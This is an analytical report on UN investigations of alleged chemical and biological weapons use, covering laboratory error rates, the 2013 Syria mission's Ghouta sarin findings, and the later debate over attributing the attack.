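In the OPCW's toxin trial, 14.8 per cent of the laboratories reported false positives. This can serve as a rough error rate for estimating how much a second laboratory helps. At that rate, two independent laboratories would both wrongly report poison in about 22 of 1,000 clean samples (0.148 × 0.148 ≈ 0.022). The true rate is probably lower, because the test was difficult and the figure counts laboratories, not samples.

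Shared mistakes wear that advantage away, as the table shows.

| When the UN reports poison | False reports per 1,000 clean samples |
|---|---|
| One laboratory finds it | 148 |
| Two independent laboratories both find it | 22 |
| Both find it, but the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 74 |
| Both find it, but the second repeats all of the first one's mistakes | 148 |
| At least two of three independent laboratories find it | 59 |

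A third laboratory makes a false report more likely if the team goes with the majority. The first two would disagree about 252 of the 1,000 clean samples, and the third would agree with the mistaken laboratory in about 37 of those cases. But a third laboratory also makes the UN less likely to miss a real attack. If each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a poison that is present, two will both find it in 81 per cent of cases, and at least two of three will find it in 97 per cent.

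The drafters did not say how the team should weigh three results. The team would do better to find out why the first two laboratories disagreed than to accept the majority result. One laboratory may have used a more sensitive method, for example, or received a sample with less of the contaminated soil in it.

Choosing laboratories that use different techniques would make shared mistakes less likely. For the same reason, Spiez Laboratory wants each laboratory to master several techniques that rely on different principles. Participants at its 2025 workshop suggested that a hub laboratory could process the samples and divide them among the others. That might spare a field team delicate work in a hot tent, but contamination at the hub could reach all three sets of samples and undo much of the benefit of using separate laboratories.

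Testing in more laboratories cannot detect a problem that was already in the sample when it was collected. If someone pours sarin on the ground before the team arrives, every competent laboratory will find sarin. The 1984 tabun result had this weakness, because two laboratories agreed that the liquid was tabun but could not tie it to a bomb.

### From results to a report

The experts write their report as soon as they can, without a fixed deadline. It describes where they went, what they collected, whom they interviewed and who was on the team at each stage. The model report in UNODA's appendices has separate annexes for each laboratory's results, the chain of custody, and the tags and seals, so a government that doubts a result can trace it back to a particular sample.

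In their conclusion, the experts state how far they have substantiated the allegation, and they may estimate the probability that it is true. The drafters set no standard of proof and no vocabulary for degrees of confidence. The experts can therefore conclude "probably", which suits cases like Mozambique, where the evidence was poor. But two teams could use "confirmed" for different amounts of evidence, and an accused government could exploit that. A short scale of defined terms would help, and the Secretary-General could add one to the appendices without reopening the main text.

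### Why disease is harder to investigate

Unlike sarin in a bomb crater, a germ in a patient can have a natural origin. Even after a perfect laboratory result, a biological team must work out whether the germ spread naturally, escaped from a laboratory by accident or came from an attacker.

An outbreak may begin weeks before anyone asks the Secretary-General to investigate. By then some patients have recovered and others are buried, which makes sampling harder. The samples local doctors took in the first days may be the best ones left, but the UN has no control over their chain of custody. The team has to decide whether to accept the doctors' results, test the samples again or collect new ones. Under the appendices, a field test with a portable detector may be enough to identify a chemical, but the laboratories must confirm any biological result.

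According to Spiez Laboratory, laboratories first identify the agent, then characterise it in enough detail to look for differences between a natural outbreak and a man-made one, and finally compare it with other evidence to find a source or a culprit. Epidemiologists meanwhile look for unusual signs in who fell ill, where and when. Jakob and colleagues list several such signs, but most of them can have an innocent explanation.

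| What investigators find | Why it is suspicious | How it could be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| A disease outside its usual region or season | Someone may have brought it there | A traveller, imported animals or unusual weather |
| Many cases in an unexpected age group or population | An attacker may have targeted them | Shared food or crowded housing |
| Unusually severe illness, or drugs that fail | Someone may have selected or altered the strain | Natural mutation or overuse of antibiotics |
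| Signs of genetic engineering | Someone altered the germ in a laboratory | An accident during legitimate research |
| A close match to a strain kept in a laboratory | It may have come from that laboratory | The laboratory may have collected it locally in an earlier outbreak |

Signs of genetic engineering show only that the germ has been in a laboratory. Scientists also alter pathogens for medical research, sometimes in ways that make them more contagious. A completely natural strain doesn't rule out deliberate use either. Jakob and colleagues think that terrorists, and states without advanced laboratories, would be more likely to use existing pathogens.

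Laboratories need good records of known strains to compare samples against, and participants in the Spiez workshops have been building a database of reference genomes for UNSGM teams. The database should help to trace a strain that researchers have already sequenced, but a secret weapons programme would presumably not add its own strains.

One odd feature is not enough to show that an outbreak was an attack. Suppose that one in 1,000 unusual outbreaks is an attack, and that a certain feature is ten times more common in attacks than in natural outbreaks. Finding it raises the chance of an attack only to about 1 per cent. A second, independent feature of the same strength raises it to 9 per cent, and a third to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a case that a government reports to the UN would probably start with higher odds. But the features may be related, in which case the second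 and third would add less. An altered strain, for example, might cause both severe illness and drug failure.

Evidence from outside biology can be more decisive. A sprayer with traces of the germ in its tank would be hard to explain innocently. Purchases can also reveal a programme. Iraq's growing imports of culture media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, drew the attention of the UN inspectors who eventually exposed its biological weapons programme. In Cologne, a man's large online order of castor beans, from which ricin can be made, helped the German authorities prevent an attack. Jakob and colleagues suggest that UNSGM teams could search open data for similar clues, though they warn that such clues are not proof by themselves.

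### Results that outsiders can check

UNSGM teams have to convince governments as well as other scientists, and some of those governments will be looking for a reason to reject the result. Spiez Laboratory expects challenges to results to be more likely in biological cases, so it is working on quality and reporting standards for biological laboratories.

According to Jakob and colleagues, participants at the first Spiez workshop in 2015 discussed automated systems that identify the germ in a sample. The participants saw that such a system could be scientifically useful but still a "black box" to outsiders, who would struggle to see how it had reached its result. An accused government could challenge the result without proving it wrong. It could ask why the system identified the germ as plague rather than a harmless relative, and if the UN's experts could not explain, undecided states might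 reasonably hesitate to accept the result.

Laboratories can measure how often a method is right by testing it on hundreds of blind samples, even if they don't understand how it works. A machine that passes this test may be more reliable than an expert who can explain every step. But the accused government can reply that the test samples were cleaner than the real ones or contained different strains. It may be right, because laboratories had trouble with such samples in the exercises.

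The experts should use the automated result as a lead and confirm it with methods that other scientists can repeat, such as growing the bacteria and sequencing their genes. The laboratories should publish the methods and keep the raw data and some of the sample, so that a sceptical government's scientists can check the work. Confirmation takes longer, and some samples are too small for a second test. For those samples, the experts should report the automated result as weaker evidence, even if they privately believe it.

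## The 2013 Syria mission and the Ghouta findings

The UN inspectors sent to Syria in 2013 worked during a civil war and needed permission from a government that the United States accused of using sarin, a nerve agent. They wrote two reports. The United Nations (2013) published the first, on the Ghouta attack, on 16 September. The second, on all the allegations, is the annex to *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2013).

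### Five months of waiting

On 19 March 2013 Syria's ambassador to the UN reported that "armed terrorist groups", the government's phrase for the rebels, had fired a rocket that morning at Khan al-Assal, a village west of Aleppo. He wrote that it had landed 300 metres from an army position, that people who breathed the smoke had lost consciousness, and that 25 people had died and more than 110 were injured. The next day Syria's deputy prime minister asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, for an impartial investigation by specialists.

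Ban set up the mission on 21 March, roughly within the 24 hours that the guidelines allow for a decision. France and Britain wrote to him jointly the same day. They also reported an attack at Khan al-Assal, and added two others, one at Otaybah, near Damascus, on the same date as Khan al-Assal and one in Homs the previous December. Over the next three months Qatar, Britain, France and the United States reported more incidents.

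On 26 March Ban appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish professor, to lead the mission. Its members met in The Hague on 2 April. The UN expected an early agreement with Damascus, so an advance team flew to Cyprus on 7 April. It waited there until 12 May.

The main dispute was over scope. Syria had asked for an investigation of one attack. From March to May, Ban and Angela Kane, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, repeatedly wrote to the Syrian authorities that other governments had reported further attacks, and that resolution 42/37C obliged Ban to consider every credible report from any member state. The mission recorded these letters but not Syria's replies. Syria presumably wanted a narrower investigation, since the UN had to keep repeating its position.

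Syria's reluctance is understandable. It had reported an attack on its own soldiers and civilians, and the UN responded by asking to investigate incidents reported by governments hostile to Syria. But if a host state could limit an investigation to the attacks it reports, it could use the UN to collect evidence against its enemies while shielding its own forces. Ban could not have accepted that limit without ignoring the Assembly's instructions.

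Syria kept the inspectors out by continuing to withhold agreement on the terms. This worked as well as refusing the Secretary-General outright, and it looked much better.

The inspectors meanwhile planned the mission, trained, and drew up criteria for choosing witnesses. They visited governments that had information, including those of the United States, Britain, France and Russia. In late June and early July they worked in Turkey, where an ambulance had taken a victim from the Syrian town of Saraqueb.

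Kane and Sellström went to Damascus on 24 and 25 July at the government's invitation, and the UN and Syria settled the terms in letters of 13 and 14 August. The inspectors would have 14 days, extendable by mutual agreement, to investigate Khan al-Assal, Saraqueb and Sheik Maqsood, a district of Aleppo. States had reported twelve incidents by then, and the UN considered these three credible. Syria had reported only Khan al-Assal, so it made a concession by accepting the other two. The inspectors could also raise the remaining nine incidents with Syrian officials.

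The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after Ban created the mission. By then they expected no trace of sarin to remain in the blood or urine of survivors from Khan al-Assal, so they saw no point in testing for it.

### The team and its rules

Sellström led the 19-member mission, which had an OPCW component of 13 people and a WHO component of five. Five OPCW-designated laboratories, in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, analysed the samples. Ban had asked the OPCW to supply a team of experts, so the best-known UNSGM investigation depended heavily on a standing body with its own inspectors. The mission is therefore good evidence that the procedure works with professionals who share the same training, but weaker evidence that it would work with rostered experts who have never met.

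The inspectors prepared their sampling wipes in advance and sealed them in vials on camera. Local doctors and nurses drew the blood under the inspectors' supervision. At least one inspector stayed with each sample until the team returned to its office, where the inspectors sealed the samples for transport. On 31 August they handed the Ghouta samples to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched.

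The mission also refused to rely on samples collected by others unless it could independently verify the chain of custody. This rule affected allegations against both sides. Russia gave the mission a report of sarin in soil and metal fragments from Khan al-Assal, where Syria blamed the rebels. France provided similar results from Saraqueb, where a source close to the opposition blamed a helicopter. The laboratory behind the Russian report had performed well in OPCW proficiency tests, and the French biomedical results came from a laboratory of similar standing. The mission set all these results aside because it could not confirm who had collected and carried the samples.

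### Getting into Ghouta

In the early hours of 21 August, rockets hit Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus that rebels partly controlled. The inspectors were in the city preparing to visit the three agreed sites. Dozens of member states asked Ban to send them to Ghouta, and he told the inspectors to make it their priority. The Security Council met the same day and supported his call for a prompt investigation.

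The weather made the attack more dangerous. The temperature was falling between two and five in the morning, so the air near the ground was not rising. In such conditions a heavy gas stays low and sinks into the lower floors and basements where people shelter from shelling.

Arranging access took five days. On 25 August Kane reached an understanding with the government, and the UN made separate arrangements with the rebels, which produced a ceasefire of five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. UN staff agreed on safe roads with both sides. A local rebel leader took "custody" of the mission, which meant protecting it, controlling the crowds and helping it reach patients and witnesses. A local doctor arranged rooms for taking blood. The inspectors still did not learn their route until the last moment, and they did not know how many patients to expect.

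On 26 August an unidentified sniper fired on the UN inspectors' convoy. They went on to Moadamiyah, west of Damascus, and spent two hours there. On 28 and 29 August they spent a total of five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, to the east. The investigation on the ground in Ghouta took seven and a half hours in all, between five and eight days after the attack.

### Survivors and their blood

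Before each visit, the inspectors gave local doctors a checklist and asked them to find survivors who had been seriously ill or could describe the attack clearly, 30 in Moadamiyah and 50 in Zamalka. From these 80, the inspectors chose 36, aged 7 to 68, for medical examination.

Of the 36 survivors, 78 per cent said they had lost consciousness, 61 per cent had struggled to breathe and 42 per cent had experienced blurred vision. Six had fallen ill only after going to help others. Days after the attack, 39 per cent were still confused or disoriented and 14 per cent still had abnormally small pupils. None of the 36 had visible injuries.

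The team also interviewed 28 survivors in detail and 25 briefly, and it questioned nine nurses and seven doctors. Two brothers from Zamalka said that 40 members of their family had lived in one building and that only the two of them had survived. Of the 25 survivors interviewed briefly, 16 had lost at least two relatives.

Two of the 36 refused to give blood. Local medical staff took samples from the other 34, and urine from 15 people who had more severe signs. One pair of laboratories tested them for exposure to sarin:

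| Samples | Number | Positive, first laboratory | Positive, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, Moadamiyah | 15 | 14 (93%) | 15 (100%) |
| Blood, Zamalka | 19 | 15 (79%) | 16 (84%) |
| **Blood, total** | **34** | **29 (85%)** | **31 (91%)** |
| Urine, both places | 15 | No result in time for the report | 14 (93%) |

The laboratories agreed on 32 of the 34 blood samples. Three people also gave hair samples, none of which tested positive. In the text of the Ghouta report, the inspectors mistakenly gave the combined percentages as those for Zamalka, so the table above uses their counts.

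The inspectors had deliberately looked for the worst cases, so these percentages do not show what share of Ghouta's population breathed sarin. They did not estimate how many people died and wrote only that the attack was "on a relatively large scale".

Two foreign laboratories tested the patients' blood, and a patient could not change the results by exaggerating his symptoms. The doctors who found the patients worked in rebel-held areas, so a sceptic could suspect them of picking people who would exaggerate. That would be a serious objection if the case rested on interviews.

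### How sarin shows up in blood weeks later

Nerves activate muscles and glands by releasing a chemical messenger, acetylcholine, which the enzyme cholinesterase then breaks down. Sarin binds to the enzyme and blocks it. Acetylcholine builds up, so the pupils shrink, the mouth fills with saliva and the muscles that control breathing fail.

A doctor can measure the enzyme's activity, and low activity is a warning sign. But many insecticides are organophosphates, like sarin, and also block the enzyme. Symptoms and enzyme activity can therefore show that an organophosphate poisoned someone, but not which one.

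The laboratories looked for two kinds of sarin trace. The body quickly breaks down free sarin, and one of the products, isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (iPMPA), passes into the urine. Some sarin instead binds to two blood proteins, cholinesterase and albumin. This second trace lasts longer because it disappears only as the body replaces the proteins or the sarin detaches.

When sarin attaches to the enzyme, it loses its fluorine atom. Chemists reverse the reaction by adding fluoride to the blood sample. The fluoride pulls the remnant off the enzyme and turns it back into sarin, which they can separate from the rest of the sample and identify by mass spectrometry. An ordinary insecticide would not turn into sarin, so this test can distinguish a nerve-agent attack from accidental insecticide poisoning.

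Traces of nerve agent in blood fade at different speeds. Inspectors still found them in one soldier about a month after an alleged attack at Jobar, in Damascus, but not in blood they took from three other soldiers in the same group. At Ashrafiah Sahnaya, outside the city, a soldier's blood tested negative after only five days, although an earlier sample supplied by the Syrian government had tested positive. Dose probably explains some of the difference. Treatment may explain more, since these soldiers had received HI-6, a drug that detaches nerve agents from the enzyme they bind to.

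Death stops the process almost entirely. The woman who was taken from Saraqueb to Turkey died on 29 April, and inspectors watched the autopsy on 4 July, 66 days later. One laboratory found traces of sarin in all 12 organs and tissues, and the other found them in eight. The inspectors considered the overall pattern clear, so they did not send the samples to a third laboratory.

### Soil, metal and rockets

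The inspectors collected 30 environmental samples in Ghouta, 13 in Moadamiyah and 17 in Zamalka and Ein Tarma. They took soil, rubble, rocket fragments, bedding, a head scarf, a window seal and wipes from floors. A second pair of laboratories analysed them. The table shows counts from the final results, which the United Nations published in December.

| Place | Samples | Sarin itself, laboratory 1 | Sarin itself, laboratory 2 | Sarin or its breakdown products, each laboratory |
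|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moadamiyah | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Zamalka and Ein Tarma | 17 | 10 | 14 | 17 |

The results from the eastern suburbs are very strong. Both laboratories found sarin or its breakdown products in every sample. They disagreed on whether four samples contained sarin itself, and in three of those the second laboratory had found only a trace. The inspectors' unused wipes and solvents tested clean, so their equipment had not contaminated the samples. The OPCW had also slipped in two control samples of soil, one of which contained a marker chemical. Both laboratories found the marker and nothing suspicious in the other control.

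In September, the second laboratory reported sarin in all 17 samples, but the final table lists sarin in 14 and only breakdown products in the other three. The mission noted that the final results were more consistent between the laboratories but did not explain the revision. The change does not affect the conclusion, since the breakdown products come from sarin. Still, an accused government could use an unexplained correction to challenge the findings, and a sentence giving the reason would have helped.

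The results from Moadamiyah are harder to explain. Neither laboratory found sarin in any of the 13 samples, and a portable detector found nothing either. Yet survivors from Moadamiyah had the highest share of positive blood tests. A delay in sampling cannot explain the clean samples, because samples collected two or three days later in Zamalka and Ein Tarma tested positive for sarin.

The rockets offer a better explanation. In Moadamiyah the inspectors found a rocket motor about 63 centimetres long and 14 centimetres wide, which matched a variant of the M14 artillery rocket. The rocket had struck the corner of an apartment building, where the warhead went off or broke away. The motor then flew on into a neighbouring terrace. The inspectors never found the warhead.

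In Zamalka and Ein Tarma the inspectors found a much larger weapon, an unguided rocket with a warhead about 36 centimetres wide that could hold 56 litres of liquid, give or take six. One had landed in a field. The other had broken through a wall and a concrete floor on the roof of a five-storey building, but its front plate and casing lay outside, largely undamaged. They concluded that the warhead had probably opened before the rocket hit the roof.

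The M14 rocket that hit Moadamiyah was 14 centimetres wide and could carry far less sarin than the larger rockets used in Ein Tarma and Zamalka. The inspectors also took their samples where the end of the rocket that held no sarin had landed, so it is not very surprising that the floors and pillows there were clean. They reported "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing sarin in all three places, but for Moadamiyah this was partly an inference. Blood samples show that people there breathed sarin. The M14 most likely delivered it, since survivors fell ill after the strike and the ground held a few breakdown products, but nobody found sarin on the rocket.

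### What the inspectors could not control

The inspectors recorded most of these weaknesses themselves. They had very little time to survey the sites in Moadamiyah and had to cut several interviews short or leave out questions. They could not find out which of the patients they examined had received atropine, the standard drug for nerve-agent poisoning, or how much. They had not finished analysing the detailed interviews when they submitted the report.

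The inspectors were more worried that the sites had been disturbed. Many people had walked through all of them, and someone had clearly moved fragments in Moadamiyah before the team arrived. In the eastern suburbs, people arrived carrying other suspected munitions while the team was working. The inspectors wrote that such evidence was being "moved and possibly manipulated".

Moving a rocket can mislead investigators about where it landed and which direction it came from, so the inspectors estimated flight paths at only two of the five impact sites, where they thought the marks were good enough. Those estimates became part of a long argument over who fired the rockets, which the mission had no mandate to determine. According to UNODA, the mandate to identify those who used chemicals as weapons in Syria dates from August 2015, when the Security Council set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative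 Mechanism.

Moved fragments do much less to weaken the finding that someone used sarin. To fake that evidence, a hoaxer would have had to contaminate the rockets, the soil and a kitchen window. They would also have had to poison about 30 people badly enough for two laboratories to detect it, in a pattern that matched the accounts of doctors and neighbours.

The mission left Syria on 31 August and delivered its Ghouta report on 15 September, 25 days after the attack. This was fast by the standards of earlier UN investigations, largely because the inspectors were already in the city for another reason.

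### Sixteen allegations, seven investigations

The inspectors returned to Syria from 25 to 30 September to finish their other work. States had by then reported 16 incidents. The mission investigated seven and dropped the other nine because it had not received enough credible information about them.

Syria had reported four of the 16 alleged attacks: the one at Khan al-Assal and three on its soldiers in the days after Ghouta. The mission took up all four, and three of the 12 that only other governments had reported. This doesn't mean that the inspectors favoured Syria, because the Syrian government could bring them patients, doctors and hospital files, while France, Britain and the United States were reporting on places that they themselves could not reach. But requiring sufficient information will usually favour whoever controls the hospitals, and investigators who require it should allow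 for that.

The findings differed a great deal in strength:

| Incident (2013) | Reported by | Main evidence | Finding on chemical weapons use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August | Many states | The mission's own blood, urine, soil and rocket samples | "Clear and convincing evidence" |
| Khan al-Assal, 19 March | Syria, France, Britain, United States | Witnesses and hospital records | "Credible information that corroborates the allegations" |
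| Jobar, 24 August | Syria | Four positive blood samples from the government and one of the mission's own | Evidence "consistent with the probable use" |
| Saraqueb, 29 April | Britain, France | Organs from the autopsy in Turkey | Evidence that "suggests" use |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Syria | Positive blood samples from the government only | Evidence that "suggests" use |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | Syria | 20 blood samples, all negative | "Cannot corroborate" |
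| Sheik Maqsood, 13 April | United States | Second-hand witness statements | "Cannot corroborate" |

The inspectors had no laboratory evidence of their own from Khan al-Assal. Fighting kept them away from the village, so they interviewed survivors and rescuers whom the government had brought to Damascus. The government had taken blood samples in March but could not find them. Some witnesses described a rocket, while others told a separate UN inquiry that an aircraft had dropped a bomb.

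The mission instead used an epidemiological method derived from criteria A. B. Hill set out in 1965. The mission asked whether sarin or a similar poison could plausibly have caused the illness, whether people fell ill straight after the alleged release, and whether anything else could explain the illness. By August the government put the toll at 20 dead and 124 injured. The number of people who fell ill at once, and their symptoms, pointed to an organophosphate, and nobody suggested another cause.

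The inspectors added that no party to the war denied the attack. This is weaker support than it looks, because each side blamed the other and had no reason to deny that the attack had happened.

According to the opposition source, the helicopter at Saraqueb dropped cinder blocks with small grenades fitted into the holes, some containing tear gas and others sarin. Each munition could have held only about 200 millilitres of poison. Local hospitals treated 11 people, nine of them for mild symptoms. The inspectors could not tell how many of those nine had breathed sarin or tear gas and how many were only frightened.

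The 52-year-old woman who died was the exception. Her cholinesterase activity was about a fifth of the lowest normal value, and DNA tests confirmed that the organs were hers. The inspectors had no doubt that sarin had entered her body. But without visiting the town, they could not connect her exposure to the helicopter or to the courtyard where the munition reportedly fell.

For the Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya incidents, the government gave the mission blood that it said its doctors had drawn from soldiers soon after each incident. The mission took DNA from soldiers it met and matched all four samples from Jobar and three of the five from Ashrafiah Sahnaya to them. The matches established whose blood it was, but could not establish when the sarin got into it, because someone could have added sarin to a stored tube.

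At Jobar, the sample the mission itself took from one soldier a month later was also positive, which is probably why it wrote "probable" there. At Ashrafiah Sahnaya, all the mission's own samples were negative. Examining the ground could not strengthen the evidence in either case, because the mission reached only Jobar, and mine-clearing bulldozers had already been over that site.

The DNA tests were most useful at Bahhariyeh, where they showed that 16 blood samples supplied by the government, supposedly from 16 patients, came from only eight or nine people. The cause could have been careless labelling or deception. Every sample tested negative, and the fragment that soldiers had kept looked like part of a riot-control grenade.

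For Sheik Maqsood, the inspectors tried to find witnesses in a neighbouring country and could not reach any.

In their covering letter, Sellström and the heads of the two components wrote that chemical weapons had been used in Ghouta and, on a smaller scale, in Jobar, Saraqueb, Ashrafiah Sahnaya and Khan al-Assal. In its detailed conclusions, the mission leaned towards "yes" for all five places, but it linked the poison, the victims and the place only in Ghouta. For the other four, the inspectors said they could not verify the release or could not connect the victims to the site. The letter leaves out those reservations, so a diplomat who read only the letter would have thought the evidence was much stronger than it was.

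The inspectors also never defined their terms, so it is hard to say whether "credible information that corroborates", used for Khan al-Assal, is stronger or weaker than "consistent with the probable use", used for Jobar. The Khan al-Assal wording arguably sounds firmer, even though the mission had a positive blood sample of its own from Jobar and none from Khan al-Assal.

### Syria joins the CWC

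Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, and the same day Russia and the United States agreed on a framework for eliminating its chemical weapons. Ban welcomed both steps in his note to the Ghouta report.

The report cannot have caused Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the inspectors delivered it the day after Syria joined. The attack and other governments' reactions to it must have mattered more. When the report was published, two days after Syria joined, it provided a finding on the attack that did not depend on American or Russian intelligence.

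In the same note, Ban called an effective investigation mechanism "an important deterrent". The Ghouta attack fits poorly with that view, because the attacker fired the rockets three days after UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus to investigate chemical weapons. The attacker may have expected the ceasefire lines to keep the inspectors out, or may have correctly expected that they would not name anyone.

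### UNODA's review of the mission

When the mission ended in December 2013, Ban asked for a review of what the UN should do differently next time. UNODA ran the review with money from donor governments and held workshops in New York and Glion, Switzerland. Kane briefed member states on the results on 10 March 2015, and UNODA published the final report that May.

UNODA's *High Representative briefs member States on the lessons-learned exercise* (2015) divides the recommendations into four groups: activating the mechanism, keeping a mission unified and consistent, strategic partnerships, and information-sharing and training. Kane stressed that the UN's own departments had to work closely with each other and with the OPCW and WHO. She also asked governments to help pay for regular training of rostered experts. Both requests fit the experience of the Syria mission, for which the OPCW and WHO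 supplied 18 of the 19 team members.

UNODA concluded in *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2015) that the mechanism was "an effective, impartial and objective tool". UNODA was reviewing its own work, so this verdict needs some independent support. There is plenty of evidence of impartiality, since the inspectors rejected Russian and French samples for the same reason and declined to corroborate one Syrian allegation and one American one. The record on effectiveness is more mixed. The team worked quickly and well once it could reach Ghouta, but it arrived too late to collect useful samples at Khan al-Assal, the site of the attack that Ban had created the mission to investigate.

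## Who was responsible: the question the Syria mission left open

The inspectors who confirmed the sarin attack on Ghouta did not say who had fired the rockets, because their terms of reference asked them only to "ascertain the facts related to the allegations of use". In his covering note to the United Nations report, Ban called the attack a war crime and said the world had a moral responsibility to hold those behind it accountable, but he had no finding on who they were. The attack killed at least 1,144 people, according to a 2026 count by the Syrian Network for Human Rights cited in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

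### Does the mandate forbid attribution?

Resolution 42/37C, which gives the Secretary-General his fact-finding mandate, does not mention perpetrators. It can be read as allowing him to investigate only whether chemical or biological weapons were used. Ban seems to have read it this way, since his note describes the UN's task as determining "whether, and to what extent" allegations can be substantiated. No team sent under the resolution appears to have named an attacker.

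The other reading has more support, because who fired a rocket is also a fact. The Guidelines and Procedures let the reporting state name a suspect, so a team that has to assess the allegation could reasonably assess that claim too. They also call for laboratories to note anything that might reveal where an agent came from, which would be odd if the team could not consider its origin. The specialists who named Iraq in 1986 and 1987 worked for the same office on a looser legal basis.

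The resolution therefore probably leaves the matter to the Secretary-General, who writes each mission's terms of reference. But the host state has to accept them, and Syria took five months to agree to terms that did not cover blame.

### From rockets to a culprit

The inspectors did publish facts that others could use to look for a culprit. They recorded the types of rocket used, the direction two of the rockets had come from, and the chemicals mixed with the sarin.

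Human Rights Watch, which documents abuses in wars, published a report on 10 September 2013, before the UN's. It argued from videos, photographs and interviews that the large rockets found in the eastern suburbs had previously appeared only in government hands. It also noted that the Syrian army had the M14, the smaller Soviet-designed rocket found in Moadamiyah. This is decent circumstantial evidence, although an army can lose weapons to rebels.

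The rockets' bearings seemed to be better evidence of who was responsible. In Moadamiyah the inspectors traced a line from a crater back through a hole the rocket had made in a screen of plants, and concluded that it had come from the north-east, on a bearing of 35 degrees. In Ein Tarma a rocket motor was still lodged in soft earth at an angle that showed its path, which led back at 285 degrees, a little north of west. On 17 September Human Rights Watch plotted both lines on a map and found that they crossed at a base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, about 9.5 kilometres from each target. The group called this highly suggestive but not conclusive.

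Estimates of the larger rocket's range contradicted this. Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in January 2014 that the rocket could fly only about two kilometres. Its range was short because, by the UN's measurements, a motor 12 centimetres wide had to push a flat-fronted drum 36 centimetres wide, with some 60 kilograms of liquid inside. Sellström had already told reporters that two kilometres was a fair guess. A rocket with that range could not have reached Ein Tarma from a base more than nine kilometres away.

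The M14 can fly nearly ten kilometres, so the Moadamiyah line remained possible. But this rocket had hit a building before it reached the terrace, and the collision could have turned it. An error of five degrees would move the line sideways by about 800 metres at 9.5 kilometres. Because one line is too long and the other is doubtful, the point where they cross does not show who was responsible.

Lloyd and Postol were mainly challenging an American map that placed the launches deep in government territory. The short range they calculated put the launch site near the front line instead. This did not clear the government, because Syrian troops also held ground close to the eastern suburbs. A few analysts have argued ever since that the site was on the rebel side.

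Russia blamed the rebels from the start and called the attack a provocation meant to draw in foreign armies. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, dismissed the UN report as one-sided and complained that the inspectors had ignored evidence from Damascus. Russia's most persuasive argument was that the Syrian government had little motive, since its army was not losing the war and UN inspectors were staying in a hotel nearby. But governments at war do foolish things, so what would have been sensible is not a reliable guide to what the Syrian government did.

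### What the chemistry added

The inspectors' laboratory tables proved more useful than their compass bearings. In a column for "other interesting" chemicals, the second laboratory listed hexamine, an ordinary industrial compound, in all 17 samples from the eastern suburbs and four of the 13 from Moadamiyah. The first laboratory did not list it in any sample.

Syria made its sarin shortly before use by mixing an alcohol with a precursor known as DF. The reaction also releases hydrogen fluoride, an acid that corrodes the munition, and hexamine can absorb it. Syria later declared a large stock of hexamine to the OPCW, and Sellström said it was part of the Syrian recipe. Sceptics, including Postol, replied that hexamine has innocent sources, including explosives. Their objection had merit, because three of the floor wipes from Moadamiyah contained hexamine but no trace of sarin.

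A second marker, hexafluorophosphate, is harder to explain away. The same laboratory found it in five metal samples, four from the east and one from Moadamiyah. UN and OPCW investigators working on a later attack concluded that this compound came from making DF with hydrogen fluoride, which is so dangerous to handle that its use suggests an industrial plant. They found the same signature in DF that Syria had surrendered in 2014. In January 2018 Reuters reported, citing unnamed diplomats and scientists, that laboratories working for the OPCW had also matched the Ghouta samples to the Syrian stockpile. The OPCW has apparently never published that comparison, so outsiders cannot check it.

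A UN human rights inquiry, the Commission of Inquiry on Syria, had reached a similar view in 2014. It found that the attackers in Ghouta probably had access to the army's stockpile and the skill to handle large amounts of agent. It also said the agent used at Khan al-Assal bore the "same unique hallmarks" as the agent used in Ghouta.

That last finding complicates the question of who was responsible, because the victims at Khan al-Assal included government soldiers. Either a government weapon hit the wrong target, or someone else had obtained government sarin. A chemical match identifies where the sarin was made, but not who used it. But theft is a much poorer explanation for Ghouta. At least eight of the large rockets hit the eastern suburbs, and at 56 litres each they would have carried about 450 litres, close to half a tonne. Rebels would have had to steal that much sarin, or its ingredients,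 without anyone noticing the loss, and then fill and launch the rockets.

The evidence points strongly to the Syrian government, mainly because of the sarin's chemistry and quantity and the types of rocket used. Sellström said the government had poor theories about how rebels might have obtained sarin, but also that he did not know who was responsible.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

In 2014 the OPCW, by then responsible for chemical allegations in Syria, set up a Fact-Finding Mission. Like the UN mission, it could confirm an attack but not name the attacker. This limit soon became awkward, because the mission confirmed chlorine attacks that witnesses said involved helicopters, which only the government had.

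On 7 August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). Its task was to identify, as far as feasible, the individuals, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. It could investigate only incidents that the Fact-Finding Mission had found to be confirmed or likely chemical attacks. Three people led the JIM, supported by a staff of 23.

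The JIM blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 it found the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April.

Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples from people sympathetic to the rebels. This was a serious complaint by the standard of the 2013 mission, which had rejected samples it could not trace. But the Syrian government had also given the OPCW samples from the town, and these contained sarin too, which made it hard for Russia to argue that rebels had planted the evidence.

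Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal three times in October and November 2017, and its mandate expired. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) describes this more mildly, saying that Council members "faced disagreements". The Director-General, Fernando Arias, added that the JIM had left several important cases uninvestigated.

### The OPCW starts naming attackers

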